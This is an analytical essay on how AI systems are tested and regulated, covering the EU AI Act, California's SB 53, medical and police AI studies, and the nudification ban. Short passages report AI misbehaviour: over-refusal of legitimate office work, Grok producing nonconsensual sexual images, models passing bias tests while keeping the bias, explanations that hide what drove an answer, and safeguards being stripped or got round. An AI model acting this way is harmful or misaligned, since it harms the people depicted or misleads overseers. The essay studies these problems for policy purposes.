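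American courts did not adopt Zittrain's remedy. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Apple from claims over a fake cryptocurrency wallet that stole its users' money, even though Apple controlled which apps it offered and had approved this one.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, puts duties on manufacturers whether their products are open or locked. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network. Manufacturers must design products securely and fix flaws for a stated support period, and they cannot use licence terms to avoid these duties to the regulator. The EU's new product liability law, not the Act, covers compensation for victims.

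Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the deadline as 24 hours. Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline lists further technical standards as expected at the end of October 2027, which would leave manufacturers six weeks to apply them.

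Products sold before December 2027 escape most of the Act unless the maker substantially modifies them afterwards. The duty to report problems still applies to them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, even after the maker stops supporting the product. But a maker has to report only the problems it knows about and need not search its old products for others. Millions of older devices will therefore stay in use with flaws that nobody has a duty to fix.

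The Act also addresses Zittrain's worry that makers and governments could use automatic updates to access a machine after its sale. It requires makers to turn on automatic security updates by default where practical, and to let owners switch them off.

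## What changes when an AI system is no longer built for one task?

A fault in an AI system that gives advice is harder to define than a security flaw, which is fairly clear for a manufacturer to find and report. For years developers avoided most of this difficulty by building each system for one task and deciding what counted as a right answer before they started.

### How a single task made AI testable

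Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensing layer at the back of the eye, long before the patient notices anything. In April 2018 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina and reports whether the damage is more than mild. It was the first device the FDA allowed to give a screening result without a doctor also reading the image.

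Programs like this learn from labelled examples, in this case photographs that specialists have already graded. During training, a computer compares the program's answers with the labels and adjusts the program to reduce the difference, so the developer measures errors from the start. The company then ran a trial with 900 patients at ten clinics, having decided beforehand that the program had to detect at least 85 per cent of patients with the disease and clear at least 82.5 per cent of those without it. The program detected roughly 87 per cent and cleared roughly 90 per cent.

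The FDA's authorisation is just as narrow as the trial. It covers adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, and it specifies the camera. A clinic that tried the program on patients with glaucoma would have no evidence that it worked.

IDx-DR had no equivalent already on sale, so its maker could not rely on a comparison as AECL had. It had to show that the program was safe and effective for its stated use, and makers of similar programs could then compare theirs with it. Because retraining changes the product that the FDA reviewed, Congress in 2022 let makers agree with the agency on a plan for future changes. They can then update a program within set limits without a new application.

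Police facial recognition has a single task too. A live system compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. Police set the threshold score above which it alerts an officer. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the program that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used. At the usual threshold it picked out 89 per cent of the people on the list, and with a watchlist of 10,000 faces it raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000. The laboratory found no significant difference between ethnic groups at that threshold, but at lower ones Black people set off more of the false alerts.

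In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a July 2026 paper about policing, Relins and Birks point out that developers could not build an AI system for one task without doing much of the safety work, because they had to define the task, inspect the data and count the errors. Building these systems was also slow and expensive, which kept their number low enough for regulators and auditors to follow.

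### A triage classifier and 1,000 patients

A hypothetical example shows how much such a test can reveal. An emergency department wants a program that does triage, sorting arriving patients by urgency, from the nurse's notes. The *MIMIC-IV-Ext Triage Instruction Corpus* (2025) is one source of suitable data, with 9,629 emergency cases matched to a standard severity scale. Suppose the hospital tests the program on 1,000 labelled cases that the developer never used in training, and that 200 of those patients were urgent. The hospital also separates the 300 patients who needed an interpreter from the 700 who did not.

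| | All patients | No interpreter | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| Urgent cases | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| Urgent cases missed | 30 (15%) | 14 (10%) | 16 (27%) |
| False alarms among the rest | 90 of 800 (11%) | 63 of 560 (11%) | 27 of 240 (11%) |

The program gets 880 of the 1,000 cases right, or 88 per cent, but a program that called nobody urgent would still get 80 per cent right. A nurse would find it more useful to know how often the program is right when it marks a patient as urgent, which is about two times in three (170 of 260). It would also help to know that about one in 25 of the patients it does not mark are urgent (30 of 740).

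The program misses urgent patients far more often when they needed an interpreter. Sixty urgent patients is a small group, so some of the gap could be luck. With miss rates p₁ and p₂ among n₁ and n₂ urgent patients, the uncertainty in the gap is:

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The standard error here is about 6 percentage points. The measured gap is 17 points, and a conventional 95 per cent range extends about two standard errors either side, so the true gap probably lies between 4 and 29 points. The hospital can be fairly confident that a gap exists, but not of its size. It can collect more cases, ask the developer to retrain the program on more interpreted interviews, or refuse to buy it.

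### The same patients in prose

Now suppose the hospital drops the classifier and has a general-purpose model write a paragraph about each patient for the doctor on duty. Staff can still check whether each summary gives the right age and mentions every drug in the notes. But these checks do not give an error rate for the task, because nobody has defined a correct summary. Leaving out a blood-thinning drug could be fatal for a patient with a head injury but may matter very little for one with a rash. A summary can also mislead without saying anything false, for example by opening with the patient's history of anxiety and leaving the chest pain to the last line. Doctors might disagree about whether that summary is acceptable.

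The gap between the two groups of patients also becomes harder to find. The model might more often describe patients who needed an interpreter as confused. Some of them were confused, so a reviewer cannot mark any one of those sentences wrong, and would have to compare hundreds of summaries to see the pattern. Relins and Birks give the example of a model that describes one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" where it would describe another's as "distressed".

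Checking the summaries also takes much longer than checking the classifier. The hospital can rerun the classifier on its labelled cases in minutes whenever the developer changes it. If a doctor needs five minutes to compare a summary with the notes, checking 1,000 summaries takes about 83 hours. The hospital has to repeat this when the developer updates the model, and arguably also when somebody rewrites the prompt, the written instruction that staff give the model.

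Much of this depends on what the hospital asks the model to do. If the hospital has the same general-purpose model answer only "urgent" or "not urgent", it can fill in the whole table again.

### The case for a pause in policing

Relins and Birks think the problem comes with the model, however narrow the product around it looks, and that a system with a general-purpose model at any step should count as general-purpose. On accuracy, they cite a 2025 study in which AI-written computer code that passed automatic checks was often still unfit for use. They also say that findings from one setting carry over poorly to the next.

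Bai and colleagues (2025) found that models which passed direct tests for prejudice still linked race with crime and weapons in indirect tests. If that is right, a developer can train a model to pass the standard tests and leave most of the bias in place.

A general-purpose model's explanations are also hard to check. With a risk score, an engineer can change one input at a time and see how far the score moves. A general-purpose model will write a plausible reason for any answer, and Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that these reasons often omit what produced the answer. A police force that rents a commercial model cannot look inside it to find the real cause. This could also matter in medicine. Since 2016, American law has exempted some software that advises doctors from device regulation, provided the doctors can review the basis for its advice themselves. A fluent but unreliable explanation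 could appear to meet that condition.

Their argument about accountability is weaker. They say an officer reads a model's analysis as if a colleague had written it, and is therefore less likely to question it than a score. They cite an experiment with nearly 77,000 people, in which the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But that experiment tested political persuasion, which police summaries are not tuned for, so it is unclear whether ordinary summaries have the same fault.

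Most official guidance relies on expert evaluation or human review. Relins and Birks object that an expert needs agreed criteria, a method and earlier findings, and that none of these yet exists for general-purpose models in police work. Their objection to human review is more fundamental. An officer can review a risk score without redoing the calculation, by drawing on other information such as knowledge of the person's circumstances. To find the errors in a summary, however, the officer needs to know what a correct summary would contain, and that means reading the file, which takes up the time the summary was supposed to save.

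This is right about omissions but less so about other errors. If the summary links each statement to a line in the file, a reviewer can check those statements quickly. But nothing marks where a fact is missing, so a reviewer can find omissions only by reading the whole file. A force could thoroughly review one summary in twenty to estimate how often the model leaves things out, but that would not protect people whose summaries nobody checked.

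Relins and Birks want police to prefer a purpose-built tool wherever they can build one. They call for a pause on operational use of general-purpose models in policing until researchers know how to test them on particular police tasks and have enough results. An independent regulator would decide when to lift the pause, and could suspend a use if the developer changed the model. Relins and Birks expect police to adopt the technology eventually and do not oppose that, but they want the testing done first because a force that has paid for a tool and come to depend on it will find it hard to give up.

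### Purpose-built systems failed too

Relins and Birks acknowledge that purpose-built AI has a poor record in criminal justice, but their account of how it was built describes good practice more than what developers usually did.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black people and 23 per cent of white people as higher risk. The maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending in either group. Both sides' figures were broadly right. Statisticians then showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards of fairness. Counting the errors made the disagreement precise, but a court still had to choose which standard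 to use.

Medicine has similar cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from Epic, which sells medical records software, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays and found in 2021 that it had missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had never checked whether the program was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer kept the details of its training data confidential, so this kind of secrecy predates general-purpose models.

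Knowing about a program's errors is not always enough to get them fixed. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests of another program, which police used to search a national database for suspects' faces. At one setting it returned false matches in 5.5 per cent of searches for Black people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 0.04 per cent for white people. According to the Guardian, police chiefs had raised the setting in 2024 after learning of the bias, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were losing leads.

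Human review did not always catch the errors of purpose-built systems. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches, after a facial recognition search wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a security video. The match report included a warning that the match was not grounds for arrest. Before the arrest, police showed his photograph in a line-up to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the same video, and the contractor picked him out.

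This record undermines the idea that building a narrow tool makes its developer careful. But it supports Relins and Birks' preference for narrow tools, because with COMPAS and the sepsis program, outsiders could count and publish the errors without the maker's help. Nobody could do the same for a year of police summaries without first deciding what a good summary is.

### Testing one task at a time

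General-purpose models do sometimes have a settled standard of success. Microsoft's diagnostic study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, set one. An earlier preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describes the design. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short description of the patient and asks for any history or tests that seem useful. A separate AI model, called the gatekeeper, has the case file and releases a finding only when specifically asked for it. The researchers then score the final diagnosis and add up the cost of the visits and tests.

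Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, runs a general-purpose model as several agents that propose diagnoses and challenge one another's conclusions. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that it diagnosed 83.2 per cent of the journal cases correctly, against 36.1 per cent for generalist doctors with reference materials. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that doctors without reference materials got only 22 per cent right. The *Science* paper added 325 emergency patients who were later admitted to hospital. On those cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3 per cent and the doctors 46.8 per cent. MAI-DxO's tests also cost between a third and a half as much as the doctors' tests.

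Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt and no agents scored 78.9 per cent on the journal cases, at an estimated $8,400 per case. Adding Microsoft's agents raised the score by about four points and cut the cost by about $3,000 per case, but made no significant difference on the emergency cases. The agents helped GPT-5.5, a later model, more on the journal cases, raising its score from 72 to almost 87 per cent according to Inc. Russia. On the emergency cases, it scored about 85 per cent with or without them. So a hospital can measure the error rate of a model that nobody built for diagnosis, as long as it defines the task and has the right answers.

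The headline figures make the comparison with doctors look more informative than it is. Microsoft compared its system with generalists working alone, but hospitals usually give cases like the journal's to specialists or teams. The 36 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how often such patients get the right diagnosis in practice. The journal also publishes its cases, so a model may have been trained on some of them. That is less likely with the emergency cases, which come from a database open only to approved researchers.

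Even this test depended on judgement about the right answers. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected the reference diagnosis used for scoring in 13 of them (18 per cent). The error rate in the unreviewed records could be similar, or lower if the reviewers started with the doubtful ones. Where a file had no answer to a question, the gatekeeper could supply a finding that nobody had observed in the patient. The emergency set also left out patients who went straight to intensive care. The study scored only diagnoses, not treatment or patient outcomes.

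Some studies have tested AI in conditions closer to ordinary care. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model the records of real emergency patients at three points between triage and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 per cent of cases, against 55 per cent for doctors, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). With only 76 patients, the difference was about nine people. The model worked alone and from text, so the study does not show whether doctors diagnose better with its help. In October Google and Beth Israel published a study in *The Lancet* that tested Google's AMIE system in real urgent-care visits while doctors watched, Inc. Russia reports.

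All of this evidence is about diagnosis. A hospital that let staff summarise notes with the same model because of the 83 per cent would be relying on a test of a different task. So would a patient at home who describes the symptoms badly and has no file for a gatekeeper to consult. Medical device law offers that patient little protection, because it depends on the use a maker declares. A chatbot company that tells people not to rely on its answers for diagnosis has declared no medical use, so the FDA does not generally treat the chatbot as a device.

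A model labelled as built for one purpose may still perform many tasks. Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group, is developing a model with Microsoft that it describes as "purpose-built for healthcare", in contrast to general-purpose models. Healthcare covers many tasks, of which finding retinal damage is only one. If the model can diagnose, summarise and advise, the hospital will need a separate test for each, and Relins and Birks would class it as general-purpose.

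The number of tasks is the main limit on this kind of testing. Microsoft needed 629 cases, and doctors to attempt them, to test one task. A police force can start using the same model for a new task as quickly as someone can write a prompt, and if it finds 200 uses, it will not run a study for each. Outside auditors can examine a developer's safeguards, and the EU now regulates general-purpose models themselves, but neither produces an error rate for one hospital's summaries.

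The Boston hospital's next study suggests how a pause could work. Relins and Birks say each organisation has to gather its own evidence under operational conditions, which seems to conflict with stopping operational use. At Beth Israel, patients who agree will talk to Microsoft's system while receiving their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. A police force could likewise run a model alongside its ordinary work, or on closed cases, and let nobody act on the results until researchers had checked them. A pause that allowed such trials would be reasonable for summaries that affect someone's liberty or a child's safety. Without the trials, the evidence needed to end the pause might never be gathered.

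### Uses that nobody approved

A pause affects only the uses that a police force knows about. To get facial recognition, a force had to buy it, so someone signed a contract and could say what the program was for. An officer can open a chatbot on a phone without any such contract. Relins and Birks say that staff have driven the spread of general-purpose AI in policing as much as official projects have. They cite a survey of more than 900 British public service professionals, published in 2024, in which 22 per cent said they used generative AI at work. When staff adopt a tool themselves, the organisation has not chosen its purpose or tested it, and may never learn that a model wrote the text.

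A ban would be hard to enforce and might only teach staff to hide what they do. An approved tool that keeps a log would let the force see what officers ask for, but it would also encourage officers who had not yet tried AI to start using it. Logging seems the better choice, since a force cannot correct errors in text it doesn't know a model wrote.

Many of these uses look trivial. Official guidance often reserves close scrutiny for high-stakes uses, but Relins and Birks object that the stakes depend on who reads the text later. For example, a supervisor may rely on a routine incident summary to decide whether a child needs protection.

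Errors also add up in uses that seem too minor to review. Suppose 5,000 officers each use a model to draft two reports a shift and work 200 shifts a year, producing two million reports. If one in 1,000 contains a serious mistake that the officer overlooks, the force files 2,000 such mistakes a year. Officers make mistakes in their own reports too, and hardly anyone counts those, so the model might still be an improvement. But officers' mistakes vary, whereas a model may repeat the same one at every station. If it tends to describe a certain group as threatening, that description will appear in files across the force.

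Relins and Birks suggest treating all police work as high-stakes. That would avoid arguments over which tasks count as high-stakes, but a shift timetable would then need the same scrutiny as a witness statement. A force could instead check the records that other people will rely on. It could mark every passage that a model drafted and compare a random sample with the officer's notes or the camera footage. The force could then estimate the error rate in its own reports, although colleagues would already have acted on some of them.

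## Should the law attach to the model, the company or the use?

A police force that checks a sample of its own reports may find that a model keeps describing one group as threatening, but the force cannot retrain the model. Legislators who want such faults fixed have to decide whether to regulate the model before anyone uses it, the company that trains it, or the people and firms that use it. The EU started by regulating uses, and soon had to decide how to treat companies that declared no particular use for their models.

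### How general-purpose models broke the EU's scheme

In April 2021 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted the "risks of specific uses of AI" into four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. Makers of systems for high-risk uses, which included hiring, credit scoring and much police work, had to manage the risks, check the training data, keep records and provide for human oversight. Most other systems had few duties or none. A system's level depended on the intended purpose its maker declared.

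A language model that can rank job applicants, but that its maker offers for almost anything, is much harder to place in such a scheme than a program built only to rank them. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), which the Slovenian presidency circulated that November, proposed treating general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, so that selling or using one would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. The maker of a narrow hiring tool would then have had a long list of duties, while the maker of a model that could do the same job, and dozens of other high-risk ones, would have had none. The duties would have fallen on whoever gave the model a purpose, usually a smaller firm that had not seen the training data.

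The Council later reversed itself. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the Czech presidency proposed in 2022 that high-risk general-purpose AI should meet all the obligations of high-risk systems. The proposal had the opposite fault. Almost any capable model could end up in a high-risk product, so its maker would have had to assess it for hiring, policing, education and every other listed use, including many that no customer had in mind.

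ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the EU's AI Act was still in draft. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for "foundation models", its name for general-purpose models, whatever the risk level of the products built on them. Negotiators came close to a compromise in October, with stricter duties for a top tier of models. France, Germany and Italy then pressed for codes of conduct in place of rules, but the Parliament's approach seems to have prevailed in the deal of December 2023, Agence Europe reported. The Act now regulates general-purpose models separately from their uses.

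### What the Act requires of a general-purpose model

A developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU has duties under the AI Act wherever it is based. It must keep technical documentation for regulators, tell downstream providers what the model can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers that release a model's weights under a free and open licence are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

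Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The developer of such a model must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, but can argue that the model is not dangerous. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the group, for example because very many businesses rely on it.

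Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Hardly any modifications come near that. But Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that anyone who has a model's weights can often remove its safeguards with very little computing. A firm could therefore strip the safeguards from an open-weight model without taking on a model provider's duties, although the Act's rules on systems and uses would still apply to what it sold.

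A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published the same month, explains how developers can meet their duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and singles out harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, and the European Union's July 2026 amendment describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". Developers can rely on the code as evidence that they comply, but the law does not presume compliance because they signed it.

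### The timetable since July 2026

The same amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added new bans. It also postponed the rules on high-risk uses because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new dates will not move again, even if the standards are late.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work |
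| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine model developers; chatbots must identify themselves as AI; users must disclose deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on tools that make sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material; older generative systems must mark their output as AI-made |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on models released before August 2025 |
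| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The EU added the rules on models last, but they apply more than two years before the rules on high-risk uses, which were the core of the 2021 proposal. High-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. That test is workable for a medical scanner, but it will be much harder to apply to a product built on a model that its developer updates every few weeks.

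Once the high-risk rules apply, a firm that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose will become its provider. If a recruitment agency sets up a chatbot to rank applicants, for example, the agency will have to show that the result is accurate and fair. Under the amendment, the chatbot's maker must help by handing over documentation, describing known failures and giving technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Careful makers will presumably include that restriction in their terms. The amendment partly closes this gap by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any firm that supplies a model for it. Draft Commission guidelines add that such a restriction will not protect a maker whose marketing promotes high-risk uses.

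### Counting the operations

Regulators can estimate a language model's training operations from two numbers, its parameters and the amount of text in its training. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, and about twice as much work again to adjust the parameters afterwards. That makes six operations:

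training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Meta's own figure and is nearly four times the EU threshold.

The other method estimates the total from chip time. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of it, on chips that can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second. At full speed they would have done 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so they must have averaged about 35 per cent of their top speed. An outsider who knew only the hours and guessed a speed between 20 and 50 per cent of the maximum would have estimated a total between 2.2 and 5.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold throughout.

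The main attraction of computing power as a measure is that a developer can calculate it before training starts. Tests of a model's abilities cannot be run until the model exists, and their results depend on the tester's skill. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, argued in 2024 that computing power works best as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

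The compute threshold is much weaker as a measure of danger. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model five months after Llama 3.1. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold and less than a tenth of Llama's total. DeepSeek reported that V3 did better than Llama on most tests, yet a regulator who relied on the threshold alone would have examined only Llama.

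Training also keeps getting more efficient. According to Baily and colleagues, the cost of training a model halves every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over two years. Meanwhile, more developers can afford to train with 10^25 operations. Going by Meta's figures, this takes about eight million chip-hours, or roughly $16 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models trained at this scale. The fixed limits on computer exports in the 1990s went out of date in a similar way.

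Ball adds that many thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, although these were clearly among the most advanced. Developers make such models by giving a finished language model further training on problems with checkable answers, which at first added little to the total computing used in training. The EU's guidelines now include this later training in the count, but not the computing a model uses while it works on an answer, which also improves its results.

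The EU's threshold is better designed than these problems suggest, because it creates only a presumption. The Commission can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it, and it can change the number without a new law. These powers help only if its officials notice the next model like V3 in time. The July 2026 amendment did not change the number.

### The case for rules on the model

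There is a good argument for regulating models even if the threshold is crude. A model's faults carry over into the products built on it, so it costs less for one developer to look for them than for every hospital and bank to do so separately. The firms that build those products can add a filter or rewrite the instructions, but they usually cannot see the training data or retrain the model. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model after release, so a dangerous one can only be stopped beforehand.

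Ball accepts that some safety work belongs to developers but doubts that "the model" is a stable thing to regulate. Developers already change a model's parameters almost weekly, sometimes without an announcement, and researchers are working on models that learn continuously. A law that requires a safety report for each new model has to define how much change makes a model new. The EU's one-third rule sets that threshold for outside firms by the amount of computing used in an update, which is a poor guide to the update's effect on behaviour.

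### The case for rules on the company

Ball proposes regulating the company instead. The rules would then cover its research, security, decision-making and all its models, including those it only uses internally. Only a few companies work at the frontier of AI, so a government could keep track of them without a large new agency. Companies also change more slowly than their products.

Internal use is the strongest reason for attaching the law to the company. A developer may use a powerful model in its own research for months before releasing it, and a rule that starts when the model goes on sale would miss that period. Most rules on use would miss it too, because the only users are the developer's own staff.

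In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous and that the bill applied whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. If the developer's revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, it counts as a large frontier developer.

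A large developer must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model escaping its developer's control. Large developers must also provide the state with summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not punish staff who warn of catastrophic danger.

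SB 53 places its duties on the company, but still uses the number of operations used to train a model to decide which companies it covers. Its revenue test also has a gap, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product has almost no revenue, and would have only the lighter duties however advanced its models were. Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan have suggested looking at how much a company spends on AI research, which would bring such a laboratory under the heavier duties.

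A bigger weakness is that the company writes its own plan. The law punishes a company that breaks its plan or misleads the public about it, but doesn't set a safety standard for models. That may be sensible while nobody knows what the standard should be, and the plan does give outsiders something to hold the company to. But this approach rewards a cautious company less than one that promises little. Rules that apply only to the company also do nothing about the thousands of people who may download and change an open-weight model.

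### The case for rules on the use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model. Their example is a phishing email, which tricks people into giving away passwords. The text may read like an ordinary message from a bank or an employer, and the harm comes from the link and the sender. The model that writes the text has no information about either. If the developer trains the model to refuse anything that might be phishing, it will refuse a lot of legitimate office work, and criminals can use another model or write the email themselves. Email providers can do more to stop phishing, because they see the sender, the link and the thousands of identical copies.

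Rules on use have other advantages. Fraud, discrimination and negligence are already illegal, and those laws apply whichever model someone used. A hospital or bank knows what it wants a system to do, so it can test the system on that task, as hospitals do with diagnostic programs. Rules on use also do not depend on counting the operations used to train a model.

Ball agrees that the police should enforce existing law, but has two objections to regulating use alone. First, many laws described as regulating use, such as the EU's impact assessment rules and Colorado's AI law of 2024, require paperwork from every business that uses AI in a listed field, before any harm occurs. This spreads the cost across the economy without defining responsible use. Second, if criminals use one company's AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police have 10,000 cases to investigate, while the developer,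 which might have stopped them all with one change, has little obligation to act.

The fraud example answers Narayanan and Kapoor well when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can see one customer making 10,000 similar requests, much as an email provider can see identical messages. The reply fails for open-weight models, which run where the developer cannot see the requests.

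Much of the remaining disagreement is about which harms matter most. Society can tolerate some delay in dealing with phishing, because banks can refund customers and filters improve after each attack, but the harm from an engineered virus cannot be reversed. Narayanan and Kapoor would still put most of the effort into defences outside the model, such as tighter control of laboratory materials, because they doubt that anyone can keep a dangerous ability out of every model for long. If they are right, rules on models and companies can at most delay the danger. Even a year's delay might be worthwhile if someone uses it to build the defences.

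### A ban that reaches general tools

The newest part of the AI Act, a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026, combines these approaches. It covers tools that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and tools that make child sexual abuse material. EU lawmakers agreed on the ban in May 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok began generating sexual images of real people without their consent in late December 2025. Grok made millions of these images, and users spread them worldwide. The Commission opened a formal investigation of Grok and the social network X in January 2026, The Record reports, and Euronews (2026) reports that some of the images showed children.

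A ban based only on intended purpose would have caught "nudification" apps, which are made to undress people in photographs, but not Grok, which its maker offers for almost any use. A provider therefore also breaks the law if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people report.

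If a general image tool undresses a person in a photograph whenever a user asks in plain words, the provider is in breach, whatever its terms of use say. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) concludes that a provider would struggle to defend itself with contract terms alone. If the tool normally refuses and one user finds an elaborate way round the filter, the provider is probably not in breach, as long as it then fixes the weakness. If someone retrains an open-weight model on pornography to produce such images, the original developer can argue that this took a significant technical modification, but whoever sells the retrained version is in breach.

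The ban treats users differently. A business that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it sets out to make such material. People who use AI privately are not deployers under the Act, so they fall under national criminal law instead. The ban does not cover cartoons, medical images or virtual fitting rooms that show no intimate parts.

It is still unclear how strict the test will be. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while the amendment's introductory text accepts those that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A filter that stops 99.9 per cent of a million such requests still lets through 1,000 images. The introductory text also ties adequacy to the state of the art, so a filter that is good enough this year may not be next year. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times (2026). On the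 day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

This test works even for general-purpose tools because the law defines the forbidden output precisely. A tester can send a tool 1,000 plain requests and count how often it produces that output. Only consent depends on facts outside the image, and a general tool can avoid that question by refusing all such requests. The same approach could extend to other outputs that are harmful whoever asks for them. It would not work for bad medical advice or a misleading police summary, because the law would first have to define good advice or a good summary.

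### China's rules for services

China also started by regulating single applications. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued rules for recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Its rules for "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes, took effect in January 2023. ChatGPT was released after those rules were drafted but before they took effect. The regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect that August.

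The measures apply to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China. They do not cover companies that use a model only for their own staff or research. The provider is responsible for the service's content and training data. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The draft required output to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. The final text requires only that providers take effective steps to improve accuracy.

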